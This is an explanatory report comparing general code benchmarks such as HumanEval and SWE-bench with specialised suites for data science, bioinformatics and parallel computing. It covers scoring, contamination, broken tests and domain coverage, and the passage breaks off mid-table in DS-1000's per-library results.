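# Code benchmarks for bioinformatics, data science and parallel computing, compared with general code benchmarks

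## What code benchmarks measure and what the general ones contain

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic way to grade the answers. Researchers and AI companies use code benchmarks to measure how well language models can write software. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce more text. The best-known benchmarks are general ones, whose tasks need no knowledge of a particular field. HumanEval (2021) contains short Python functions, and SWE-bench (2023) contains bug reports from popular open-source software. Specialised benchmarks take their tasks, libraries and data from one field. DS-1000 covers data science, BioCoder covers bioinformatics (the use of computers to analyse biological data such as DNA sequences), and ParEval covers parallel computing, in which many processors share one calculation.

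A model's score on a general code benchmark may not predict how well it does in bioinformatics, data science or parallel computing. A model that writes a correct sorting function may still misread a genome file, or write a program that runs no faster on sixty-four processors than on one. How useful a general score is for choosing a model in these fields depends on how the benchmark scores programs and what tasks it contains.

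### From a program to a score

In the simplest design, each task has a prompt and a set of tests. The prompt might give a function's name and arguments and describe in a sentence what it should return. The model writes the function's body. A test harness, the software that runs and scores the answers, then calls the function with known inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The function earns credit only if it passes every test, and the model's score is the share of tasks it solves.

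Researchers used to grade generated code mostly by comparing its text with a reference solution, a known correct program. A common measure was BLEU, a score from machine translation that counts shared sequences of words. Text overlap is a poor measure of whether code is correct, because there are many ways to write a correct program and a wrong one can differ from the reference by a single character. For example, changing a "1" to a "0" in the oddness test of a function that adds up the odd numbers in a list can make it add up the even numbers instead.

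*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that introduced HumanEval, compared the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs written by Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, on four randomly chosen tasks. The scores overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. Four tasks is a small sample, but the case for judging code by running it hardly depends on this result, since developers judge code that way themselves.

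Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt yields different programs on different attempts. The usual score, pass@k, is the estimated probability that at least one of k programs sampled from a model passes all tests. The obvious way to measure it is to draw k programs for each problem and note whether any of them passes, but the result varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number of programs, n, count the number c that pass, and compute

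pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked at random from the n are all failures, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one success. Averaging over all the problems gives the benchmark score.

If a model writes 20 programs for a problem and 5 pass, pass@1 is 1 − 15/20, or 0.25. For pass@5, there are C(15, 5) = 3,003 ways to pick five failures and C(20, 5) = 15,504 ways to pick any five programs, so pass@5 is 1 − 3,003/15,504, or about 0.81. Chen and colleagues show that the simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁵, which gives 0.76, is biased.

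The choice of k changes what the score means. A version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem, and found at least one correct program for 77.5% within a hundred attempts. The higher figure suits a user who can run the tests and discard the failures. For a user who wants a single suggestion, the model's own word probabilities can be used to pick one program out of the hundred, which solved 44.5% of the problems.

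### HumanEval, MBPP and APPS

HumanEval consists of 164 problems that the OpenAI team wrote by hand. Each has a function signature, a description in plain English (often with an example or two), a reference solution of about six lines, and 7.7 tests on average. Codex wrote a correct function on 90% of attempts when the task was to add 1 to every number in a list, 17% when it was to sum the odd elements in even positions, and 0.5% when it was to reverse a simple cipher that rotates letters in groups of three.

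MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) is larger and simpler. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced its 974 problems, which suit beginning programmers. Each problem has a brief instruction, such as to find the elements that two lists share, and three tests. The prompt includes the tests, which show the function's name and the form of the expected output.

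According to *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), APPS contains 10,000 programming contest problems from open sites such as Codeforces and Kattis, ranging from introductory level to college competitions. The problems average 293 words, compared with a sentence or two in MBPP, and the solver must work out the algorithm from the story. Problems in the test half have about 21 tests each, and most require a complete program that reads input and prints output.

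The number of tests matters because a wrong program can pass a small set of them. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes HumanEval+, which keeps the HumanEval problems but adds many more tests, with expected outputs taken from correct reference solutions. With the added tests, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% and pass@100 by up to 28.9%, depending on the model. Many early HumanEval scores therefore counted wrong programs as correct.

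### SWE-bench and other repository benchmarks

None of these three collections requires a model to read a large body of existing code, which takes up much of a working programmer's day. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does. It draws its tasks from about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, in 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues kept the accepted changes that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and also altered the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after each change and kept the 2,294 cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

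For each task, the model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the complete codebase, which averages 438,000 lines. It must return a patch, a list of edits to the code. One task concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites, whose login function queried the database even when there was no username to look up. The human fix adds two lines that make the function return early. The model never sees the tests. Its patch succeeds if the tests that exposed the bug now pass and the older tests still do.

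In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues, partly because the prompts were long. When Jimenez and colleagues gave the models only the files that the human fix had changed, Claude 2 resolved 4.8%. Trimming those files to the changed lines and 15 lines on either side raised Claude 2 to 5.9% and GPT-4 from 1.3% to 3.4%. The bugs were the same throughout, so the amount of surrounding text can lower a score by itself, which matters when comparing benchmarks with prompts of different lengths.

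### Contamination and broken tests

Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated model can earn credit for an answer it has already seen. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to Codeforces problems, some of them in APPS. Hand-writing protects a benchmark only until publication, after which its problems spread across the web. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that compared performance on the HumanEval and MBPP problems most similar to models' training data with performance on those least similar, and found gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of the gap may arise because common problems are often easy, but ease alone is unlikely to explain a gap that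 large.

SWE-bench is more exposed, because its tasks and their fixes were public from the start. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared results on issues from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. But success rates were below 5%, so any effect would have been hard to detect.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gave much stronger evidence of contamination in February 2026. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI released in 2024, after engineers had removed the ones they judged unfair. OpenAI had one model question three others about each task over up to 15 turns, while a second model checked that the questioner had not given the answer away. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the human fix or exact details of the task's wording. This shows only that the models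 could recall the fixes when pressed. More telling is a case from ordinary testing, in which GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning on a Django task that a certain parameter had been added "around 4.1 or 4.2". The hidden tests required that parameter, but the issue never mentioned it.

In the same audit, OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that did not appear in the task. Others covered extra bugs that the original developer had fixed in the same change. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

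Scores still kept rising. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's audit found flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model that failed all of those could score no more than about 84%. Mythos 5 must therefore have passed dozens of tasks that the reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve from the description. A strong model may sometimes guess what a project's developers would have done, or it may remember their solution, and the score cannot distinguish between the two.

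OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with larger changes, as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after five months. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests failed correct patches, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

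### Where the scores stand in late 2026

HumanEval and MBPP are saturated, meaning the strongest models score so close to the maximum that the remaining differences are not very informative. By 2024 the leading models passed about 90% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a September report on the model's abilities and risks, includes no results for HumanEval, MBPP, APPS or SWE-bench Verified. APPS fell out of use without models reaching similarly high scores. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists a best overall result of about 70% on APPS, but that result is from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and doesn't show how current models would perform.

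Companies now report scores on newer repository benchmarks, where the model works as an agent, running code in steps and using the results. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the November figures for two of them. FrontierCode grades a patch on whether a project could merge it, and FrontierSWE consists of engineering jobs that can take a model close to 20 hours. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) introduced a third, with 100 tasks that practising engineers wrote for it across 87 projects and 11 languages. Pigott released 24 of the tasks and held back the other 76 to limit contamination.

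| Benchmark | Leading score | Model | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI has dropped it) | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | R&D World |
| SWE-bench Pro (OpenAI no longer recommends it) | 81.2% | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Anthropic |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Franzen |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 67.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | Pigott |
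| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Franzen |

The percentages in the table are on different scales. On the two SWE-bench sets, a score is the share of tasks solved, whereas the three newer benchmarks give partial credit or mix correctness with code quality. Pigott also chose the final tasks for their difficulty to current models, which lowers scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came second on all three newer benchmarks, and its 63.7% on ExpertCrowd-SWE was statistically tied with the leader's score.

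Newly written tasks can still have faulty tests. DeepSWE, another recent set, uses tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination. Anthropic reviewed the failures of its model Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE and found that some patches were as good as the reference solution or more thorough, but failed hidden tests that fitted only the reference. Anthropic has an interest in reading its own model's failures this way, but OpenAI's engineers found the same fault in both SWE-bench sets.

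### What a specialised domain adds

A task from a specialised field also consists of a prompt, a program and tests, but it can include up to four things that HumanEval and MBPP lack.

Much scientific code consists of calls to large packages, so the details of each package matter. For example, NumPy and pandas, two standard Python packages for numerical data, both have a function called "std" for the standard deviation. By default, NumPy divides by the number of values and pandas divides by that number minus one, so the same call gives different answers. The problems in DS-1000 require this kind of knowledge.

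Working with a data format requires knowing its conventions, which general programming skill does not include. BED and GFF are common file formats for marking positions on a genome. The first hundred bases of a chromosome run from 0 to 100 in a BED file and from 1 to 100 in a GFF file. A program that confuses the two formats can run without an error message and shift every result by one base. BioCoder includes many functions that handle biological files and sequences.

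Some tasks also require background knowledge. A programmer asked to translate a gene into a protein, for example, is expected to know the genetic code, and to know that mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of a cell, use a slightly different one. If benchmark designers put these facts in the prompt, a low score mostly reflects careless reading or poor coding, but if they leave them out, it may also reflect gaps in the model's knowledge of biology.

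Benchmarks in some fields test more than correctness. In general software, FrontierCode also grades the quality of a patch. In parallel computing the added criterion is speed, which is the purpose of running code in parallel. A program that uses only one processor can return the right answer and pass every test of its output, so ParEval also measures how fast the program runs.

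## Which domains existing benchmarks cover

Researchers have published hundreds of code benchmarks, but most use Python and test single functions. The larger benchmarks that use real software projects consist mainly of bug fixes. Suites meant to cover many fields mostly include popular ones, such as web development and data analysis, so specialized suites provide most of the coverage of bioinformatics and parallel computing.

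### A review of 672 benchmarks

Cao, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 672 code benchmarks from 2014 to 2025. They searched by date, venue and type of task, and followed references to find more. Two people read each paper separately and recorded features such as whether the benchmark's creators had checked for contamination. Where the two still disagreed after a second look, two more readers joined the discussion. Agreement between the first two readers ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

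The largest group of benchmarks, 235 (35%), tests code generation, in which a model writes code from a description. Another 85 (13%) test reasoning about code, and program repair and defect detection come next. About two-thirds of the benchmarks work at the level of single functions and 21.5% involve whole projects, but the number of new project-level benchmarks rose from 35 in 2024 to more than 90 in 2025.

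Python appears in 409 of the benchmarks, Java in 229 and C++ in 160. Cao and colleagues give Python's share as 71.5%, which is correct for a total of 572, a number that also appears in parts of their paper. Out of 672, the share is 60.9%.

The review sorts benchmarks by task, language and size of code rather than by field, so it doesn't show how many deal with biology or physics. The focus on Python affects some fields more than others, because most data science code and much bioinformatics code is in Python or R, while programs for supercomputers are mostly in C, C++ or Fortran. Reuse also spreads features of the early benchmarks. About 18% of the benchmarks supply data to later ones, and HumanEval alone has supplied at least 15.

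Seven of the 30 benchmarks that Cao and colleagues studied closely (23.3%) name no application scenario, such as assisting a programmer or writing tests. These 30 are not a random sample of the 672 benchmarks in the review, since they are mostly highly cited ones from the five most common types of task. A benchmark can also name a scenario without naming a field, since a programming assistant could serve a bank or a genetics laboratory.

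Benchmarks cover programming less well than their number suggests, because many have weak tests. Of the benchmarks that grade programs with tests, 85% do not check code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. About 80% of all benchmarks do nothing about contamination. These figures count a check as missing if the paper did not mention it, so some creators may have done more than they reported.

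### Bug fixes in repository benchmarks

In *SWE-Compass*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025) classified individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. The 2,480 tasks came from five public repository benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench-Live, SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-rebench. The categories, eight types of task and eight programming scenarios, came from coding discussions on Stack Overflow and GitHub that a language model labelled and grouped over five rounds.

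Application development, such as building websites and desktop programs, makes up 32.6% of the tasks. Infrastructure, including deployment tools and distributed systems, accounts for 22.1%, security for 7.5%, user interfaces for 3.0% and databases for 2.9%. Data science, machine learning and specialised programming together make up the remaining 31.9%. In this scheme, specialised programming means areas such as graphics, games, multimedia and networking, so neither genome analysis nor scientific simulation has an obvious place in it. Python accounts for 71.7% of the tasks.

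Xu and colleagues labelled all 2,480 tasks as bug fixes, which is probably too high. The original SWE-bench accepted feature requests as well as bug reports, and Xu and colleagues list four types of task in SWE-bench Pro. Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Eval*, labelled the 1,531 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro, and counted 1,032 (67.4%) as bug fixes. Both groups used language models to help sort the tasks, but their categories differed. Most tasks are bug fixes in both counts, but the share depends on how the labeller treats borderline cases.

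### How benchmarks differ from real requests

Shi and colleagues compared these benchmarks with what people ask coding agents to do. They sampled 20,000 sessions from an online coding service in June and July 2026, of which 14,603 involved code. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the sessions by broad and narrow task type, broad and narrow technical domain, setting, and the user's role. Shi and colleagues labelled the 1,531 benchmark tasks under the same scheme.

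They measured the mismatch with total variation distance, which compares the shares of each category in two collections:

TV = ½ × Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

Here p(v) is the share of category v in the benchmark, q(v) is its share in real requests, and the sum runs over all categories. The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the benchmark and the real requests have no category in common.

Suppose that 50% of real requests are for bug fixes, 30% for new features and 20% for data analysis, while a benchmark has 90% bug fixes, 10% new features and no data analysis. The differences are 40, 20 and 20 percentage points, which add up to 80. Half of that gives a distance of 0.40. Halving avoids counting the same 40 points twice, once as extra bug fixes and once as missing tasks in the other two categories. To match real use, the designers would have to replace 40% of the tasks.

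For the three SWE-bench sets together, Shi and colleagues found these distances from real requests:

- type of task: 0.72 for the broad label and 0.79 for the narrow one
- technical domain: 0.23 for the broad label and 0.53 for the narrow one
- setting: 0.57
- user's role: 0.25

The figure of 0.72 is partly a result of missing labels. All SWE-bench tasks fall under programming, compared with 53.1% of the labelled requests, which gives a distance of 0.47. The reported 0.72 makes sense only if the 48% of requests without a task label count as a separate category that SWE-bench lacks. The 0.79 for the narrow label probably has the same problem. The gap is still wide, because bug fixes make up 67.4% of the benchmark tasks and 13.8% of the labelled requests, which alone puts the narrow-label distance at 0.54 or more.

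In technical domain, the benchmarks are fairly close to real use at the broad level. At the narrow level the distance is 0.53, and 0.48 of that comes from debugging. The scheme treats debugging as both a domain and a type of task, and it makes up 62.2% of the benchmark tasks but 14.2% of the requests. The SWE-bench sets therefore differ from real use mostly in the type of work and less in subject, although they contain too little web development.

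These results describe the users of one service over two months, and another service might attract more scientists or more students. Shi and colleagues also built a benchmark from the sessions. Its 300 candidate tasks were within 0.03 of real use on every measure, which was almost guaranteed because an algorithm had picked them to match.

Real requests also tend to be shorter than benchmark tasks. *RealSWE* (2026) analysed conversations between developers and coding agents and found that 88% of requests contain little or nothing beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. When models received more realistic requests, the share of tasks they solved fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, and the gap between strong and weak models narrowed. A benchmark can therefore have the right mix of subjects and still give an inaccurate picture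 of how models perform in practice.

### Choosing domains by popularity

In *Top General Performance = Top Domain Performance?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) present DomainCodeBench, which covers 12 domains: blockchain, web, mobile, data analysis, connected devices, robotics, distributed systems, deep learning, games, cloud services, enterprise software and desktop software. To choose them, they collected posts from January 2020 to June 2024 on seven sites, including Stack Overflow, Hacker News and TechCrunch, and extracted keywords with a statistical method that groups words into topics. They then ranked the keywords by frequency and assigned the top 200 to fields by hand.

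Bioinformatics and parallel computing are not on the list, which is unsurprising given where the posts came from. A technology news site publishes much more about blockchain than about aligning DNA sequences, and Zheng and colleagues did not include Biostars, a question site for bioinformaticians.

*DOMAINEVAL* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) takes its six domains from an earlier suite, BigCodeBench: computation, networking, basic operations, system tasks, visualisation and cryptography. These are types of programming rather than fields of work, so a bioinformatics program could fall under several of them. The benchmark uses functions collected from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. Computation accounts for 1,705 of the 2,454 tasks, partly because projects in that area had more functions with tests.

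Popularity also affects which projects qualify in a given field. For their own 2,000-task suite, Xu and colleagues required a project to have at least 500 stars, 200 forks (copies made by other developers) and 1,000 issues and pull requests. Much research software would not meet these requirements, because a program that a few dozen laboratories rely on may be almost unknown elsewhere.

Sampling tasks from real requests can still leave out small fields. Suppose that 0.1% of requests come from bioinformatics. A sample of 300 tasks that matches real use would contain 0.3 bioinformatics tasks on average, and usually none. Leaving out the whole field adds only 0.001 to the total variation distance from real use, so a benchmark can represent programming in general almost perfectly and contain nothing from a particular science.

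Shi and colleagues also dropped requests that needed private data or remote systems they could not reproduce. A request to tune a program for a particular supercomputer would probably be excluded for both reasons.

### Choosing domains from academic papers

*DSL-Bench* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) draws its domains from research papers instead of online discussion, and its list includes bioinformatics. It covers domain-specific languages, which are programming languages built for one field. Zhou, Ye and colleagues collected 13,045 papers on these languages, grouped them with the help of a language model, and arrived at 18 fields that cover 81.3% of the papers. They then chose one language for each field. The bioinformatics language is Nextflow, which links separate analysis programs into a pipeline. Others include Verilog for hardware design, Lean for mathematical proofs and SMILES, a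 notation for molecules, for chemistry.

Parallel computing is absent here too, probably because a search for specialised languages tends to miss it. Programmers usually write parallel code in a general language such as C++, with added libraries or extensions.

DSL-Bench checks whether the language's own tools accept each answer (the syntax check) and whether the code does what the task asked (the semantic check). Across seven models and 18 languages, an average of 31.4% of answers passed the syntax check and 11.6% passed the semantic check. Differences between languages explained 77% of the variation in semantic scores, and differences between models explained 8%. Languages that demanded more specialised knowledge tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.51). A method that looked up reference material and revised the answer raised semantic scores by an average of 16.3 percentage points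 in the five languages where Zhou and colleagues tried it.

The choice of language may matter less than these figures suggest, because scores may also reflect the tasks and the strictness of the semantic checks. A Lean answer needs a complete proof that the software accepts, whereas the Nextflow check examines the pipeline's structure and data flow. The results also come from seven models, ranging from a very small one to DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.7, with none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

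Bioinformatics has only 83 tasks and scientific computing has 25, compared with 33,008 for chemistry. Zhou and colleagues give each language equal weight in their averages, which keeps chemistry from dominating, but a score from 25 tasks is not very precise.

### The main suites

DS-1000, BioCoder and ParEval cover some of the domains that general benchmarks miss. BioCoder contains 2,269 problems from 1,700 bioinformatics projects, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). The table compares these three with the general benchmarks and the suites that cover several domains.

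| Suite | Domain | Tasks | Language | Source of tasks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | General | 164 | Python | Written by hand | Tests |
| MBPP | General | 974 | Python | Written by crowd workers | Tests |
| SWE-bench | General software projects | 2,294 | Python | GitHub pull requests | The projects' own tests |
| BigCodeBench | Seven areas of programming | 1,140 | Python | Written by a language model and people together | Tests |
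| DomainEval | Six areas of programming | 2,454 | Python | GitHub projects | Tests |
| DomainCodeBench | 12 application fields | 2,400 | 15 languages | GitHub projects | CodeBLEU |
| SWE-Compass | Eight programming scenarios | 2,000 | 10 languages | GitHub pull requests | Mostly tests; also speed, test coverage and a model's judgment |
| DSL-Bench | 18 fields | 60,313 in the source pool | 18 specialised languages | Earlier benchmarks and public material | Syntax and semantic checks |
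| DS-1000 | Data science | 1,000 | Python | Stack Overflow questions | Tests and rules about which functions to use |
| BioCoder | Bioinformatics | 2,269 | Python and Java | GitHub projects | Fuzz testing |
| ParEval | Parallel computing | 420 | C++ | Written by researchers | Tests and speed |

Fuzz testing runs a program on many randomly generated inputs and compares the results with those of a reference solution. CodeBLEU extends BLEU by also comparing the structure of the two programs and how data moves through them. It still measures resemblance to a reference solution, so it shares BLEU's main weakness. Zheng and colleagues chose it because running 2,400 tasks across so many languages and frameworks would have been difficult and expensive. DomainCodeBench covers more application fields than DomainEval, but its scores are weaker evidence that the code works.

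The task counts do not measure how well a suite covers its field. DomainCodeBench is larger than DS-1000 overall, but it has 200 tasks in each domain and so has fewer for data analysis. Specialised suites continue to appear, such as *HPC-Bench* (November 2026), which covers high-performance computing, the use of supercomputers and similar machines for large calculations.

### What counts as covering a field

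Labels are the simplest way to decide which domains a benchmark covers, but they can be misleading. DomainCodeBench's closest label to parallel computing is "distributed systems", which covers tools such as Kafka and HDFS that move and store data across many machines. Writing a program that splits one calculation among many processors requires different skills. DomainEval labels each function by the topic of its whole project, so a simple text-processing function in a cryptography project counts as cryptography. General benchmarks sometimes require outside knowledge. Cao and colleagues point to an MBPP problem that asks for a function to calculate "dogs' years" without giving the conversion.

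Another standard is whether the tasks use a field's libraries. SWE-bench does quite well for data science, because its 12 projects include scikit-learn, Matplotlib, seaborn and xarray, all of which data scientists use. DomainCodeBench has no parallel computing domain, but its data analysis tasks cover some of it because they include Dask, a Python library that spreads work across many processors. But a task that involves a library does not always test how to use it. In SWE-bench's scikit-learn tasks, the model has to repair the library itself, whereas someone who analyses survey data needs to know which scikit-learn function to call and would rarely have to change its code.

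Coverage therefore depends on the kind of task as much as on the library. *CelloAI Benchmarks* (2026), which concerns assistants for high-energy physics, lists typical jobs in high-performance computing: moving an algorithm to a different type of processor, restructuring code to run fast on several machines, and writing small components that fit an experiment's own data structures. The information needed for these jobs is often in slides or old notes, not in the code. A benchmark of short, self-contained functions from the field would miss most of this work. *SimdBench* (2025) identifies a narrower gap in existing benchmarks, the lack of tasks that use SIMD instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once.

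Coverage could also mean a field's share of real work, which Shi and colleagues measured. This is a sensible standard for a general benchmark, because its score should reflect what most users will experience. But someone choosing a model for genome analysis has very little reason to care that genome analysis is a small part of all programming. They need to know how well a suite's tasks match the work people actually do in that field.

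Researchers could also use total variation distance for that comparison if they had a record of the work in each field. For now, the specialised suites use substitutes, each with its own bias. DS-1000 draws on questions people asked online, which favours the parts of data science that confuse them over those they find routine. BioCoder uses published bioinformatics code, which leaves out the one-off scripts that many analyses depend on. Researchers wrote ParEval's problems themselves, so the suite reflects their view of which parallel computing skills are worth testing.

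## DS-1000 and later data science suites

In DS-1000, the best-known benchmark for data science, a model writes a few lines of Python for each problem. Newer suites require longer functions or whole analyses, in which the model works as an agent on a folder of data files. Models score far lower on most of these suites than on HumanEval, but part of the difference comes from the wording and grading of the tasks.

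### Turning Stack Overflow questions into tests

Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) built *DS-1000* from questions on the programming help site Stack Overflow about seven Python libraries: NumPy for arrays, pandas for tables, SciPy for scientific calculations, scikit-learn for machine learning, Matplotlib for charts, and TensorFlow and PyTorch for neural networks. For each library they looked for questions with at least one vote, 1,000 views and an accepted answer, and drew a random pool of 4,500. They then rated each question on whether it included example inputs and outputs, was hard for a model, was useful, was clear, and could be graded automatically. They dropped more than half of the pool because the questions asked for explanations rather than code, and in the end 451 questions remained.

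Questions from a website are rarely ready to use as tests. Five computer science students on the DS-1000 team spent about 1,200 hours on the whole process, from choosing questions to checking the finished tasks. They wrote code that creates the data each question describes and names the variable that should hold the answer. Many Matplotlib questions showed a picture of the desired chart, which the models of the time could not read, so the team replaced the pictures with short written instructions. They also set each library to a specific version, because TensorFlow code that works in one release can fail in an older one.

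The team took reference solutions from highly rated replies, some of which were wrong. For example, one user wanted the table column names that contain "spike" but are not exactly "spike". The top-voted reply ignored the second condition, so the team corrected it and added a test for that case.

Lai and colleagues expanded 451 questions into 1,000 tasks by writing altered versions, or perturbations. Of these, 152 change only the wording or the surrounding code and keep the same solution. Another 235 need a different solution of similar difficulty. For example, a task that asked for the inverse of each column in a table was changed to ask for the exponential. The remaining 162 are deliberately harder.

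DS-1000 tasks average 140 words, compared with 23 for HumanEval prompts, but their reference solutions average 3.6 lines, compared with about six. DS-1000 solutions are shorter because library functions perform most of the computation.

### One task from question to score

One user needed random numbers from a log-uniform distribution, in which the logarithms of the numbers are spread evenly over a range. The closest function the user had found was NumPy's "uniform", which spreads the numbers themselves evenly. The model has to write the missing code to draw 10,000 log-uniform samples between 1 and e (about 2.718). The reference solution is a single call to a SciPy function, but a model could also draw numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and raise e to the power of each.

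Two correct programs will produce different random numbers, so the test cannot require an exact match. Instead, it compares the program's sample with a reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For every value x, it calculates the share of each sample at or below x, and the statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. The program passes if the statistic is at most 0.1.

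This limit of 0.1 is just strict enough to catch the obvious mistake of spreading the numbers evenly between 1 and e. The share at or below x is then (x − 1)/(e − 1) instead of the correct ln x. The two shares differ most at x = e − 1 (about 1.72), where they are 0.418 and 0.541. The difference is 0.123, so the program fails.

The task also bans "for" and "while" loops from the model's program. NumPy and SciPy can work on a whole array in one call, which is usually much faster than a Python loop that handles one number at a time. A program that draws its 10,000 numbers in a loop would pass the statistical test but get no credit. Rules that require or ban particular functions or keywords apply to 19.4% of DS-1000 tasks and to 36.4% of the NumPy ones.

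The user who asked for log-uniform numbers never mentioned speed or loops. An experienced NumPy programmer would avoid the loop anyway, so the rule tests knowledge of the field, but it is also an unstated requirement, like those OpenAI's reviewers criticised in SWE-bench Verified. Other DS-1000 rules follow directly from the question. In one SciPy task, the user asks for a method that avoids converting a sparse matrix, which stores only its non-zero entries, to an ordinary matrix and back. The rule bans the functions that do this conversion.

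### How often the scoring is wrong

DS-1000 has only 1.6 tests per task, compared with 7.7 in HumanEval, so Lai and colleagues checked how many wrong programs its tests accepted. They picked ten problems from each library and had Codex-002, OpenAI's strongest code model at the time, write 40 programs for each. They compared the automatic verdicts on these 2,800 programs with their own judgment. Of the programs the tests accepted, 1.8% were wrong, and of those the tests rejected, 0.5% were correct.

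The grading mistakes came from a few problems. The tests accepted at least one wrong program for 4 of the 70 problems (5.7%), and rejected at least one correct program for the same number. An earlier study found that the tests for 60% of APPS problems accepted a wrong program, though it used a different model and method. So few tests can be enough partly because a single test on a table with many rows checks many cases at once.

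The 0.5% rate probably excludes correct programs that broke a rule about loops, since Lai and colleagues treated such programs as failing the task. The 1.8% rate reflects the kinds of mistakes Codex-002 made. If a newer model's programs fail only on unusual inputs, its incorrect programs might pass an average of 1.6 tests more often.

### The memorisation experiment

Lai and colleagues altered the questions because they suspected that models had memorized the answers. To check, they took 20 exercises from numpy-100, a set of 100 short NumPy exercises with solutions that GitHub users had copied more than 4,700 times. They wrote a test for each one and had Codex-002 write ten programs per exercise. On the original wording, 72.5% of the programs were correct.

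DS-1000 then changes the exercises in two ways, by rewording them or by changing their meaning. One exercise asks for the position of the 100th element in an array with dimensions 6, 7 and 8. Python counts from zero, so this is element number 99, at position (1, 5, 3), because 99 = 1 × 56 + 5 × 8 + 3. The answer stays the same when the exercise is reworded as "I need to find the index of the 100th element" or as a function for the model to complete. When the meaning is changed to ask for the 99th element, the answer becomes (1, 5, 2). Neither change affects the difficulty for a person.

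Rewording the exercises lowered Codex-002's score to 50.8%, and changing their meaning lowered it to 23.6%. In 36% of the cases where the meaning changed, Codex-002 gave the answer to the original exercise. If the 36% is a share of all its attempts at those exercises, these answers make up nearly half of its failures.

Repeating an old answer to a new question is stronger evidence of memorisation than the drop after rewording, which sensitivity to phrasing could also cause. The array example is ambiguous, though, because the published solution contains the number 99. A model that mistakenly copied the 99 from the changed question into its code would give the old answer even if it had never been trained on the exercise. With only 20 exercises, the exact percentages are uncertain, but a fall of 49 points is too large to be mostly chance.

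The drops on DS-1000 itself were much smaller. For each type of change, Lai and colleagues compared the altered tasks with the original questions behind them:

| Type of change | Original questions | Altered versions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 53.2% | 49.8% | 3.4 |
| Different solution, similar difficulty | 47.2% | 38.2% | 9.0 |
| Deliberately harder | 46.8% | 21.0% | 25.8 |

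Lai and colleagues attribute the smaller drops to the answers appearing online less often than those to numpy-100. The effect varied by library. The score on PyTorch problems fell by 34.6 points when the solution changed, although that figure comes from only 11 altered problems.

Like HumanEval's hand-written problems, the altered versions were protected against memorization only until they were published, in 2022. The 451 original questions were already online. Some developers filter DS-1000 out of their training data. In *Magicoder*, for example, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed any training problem that contained a DS-1000 prompt before training a small open code model.

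### Results by library

Codex-002 solved 43.3% of DS-1000 problems when it could see the code before and after the gap it had to fill. It solved 39.2% when it saw only the text before the gap, with the rest rewritten as instructions. The table gives its higher scores by library.

| Library | Tasks | Deliberately harder tasks | Average words per task | Codex-002 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | 155 | 0 | 21 | 57.0% |
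| scikit-learn | 115 | 3 | 147 | 53.7% |
| TensorFlow | 45 | 5 | 133 | 53.4% |
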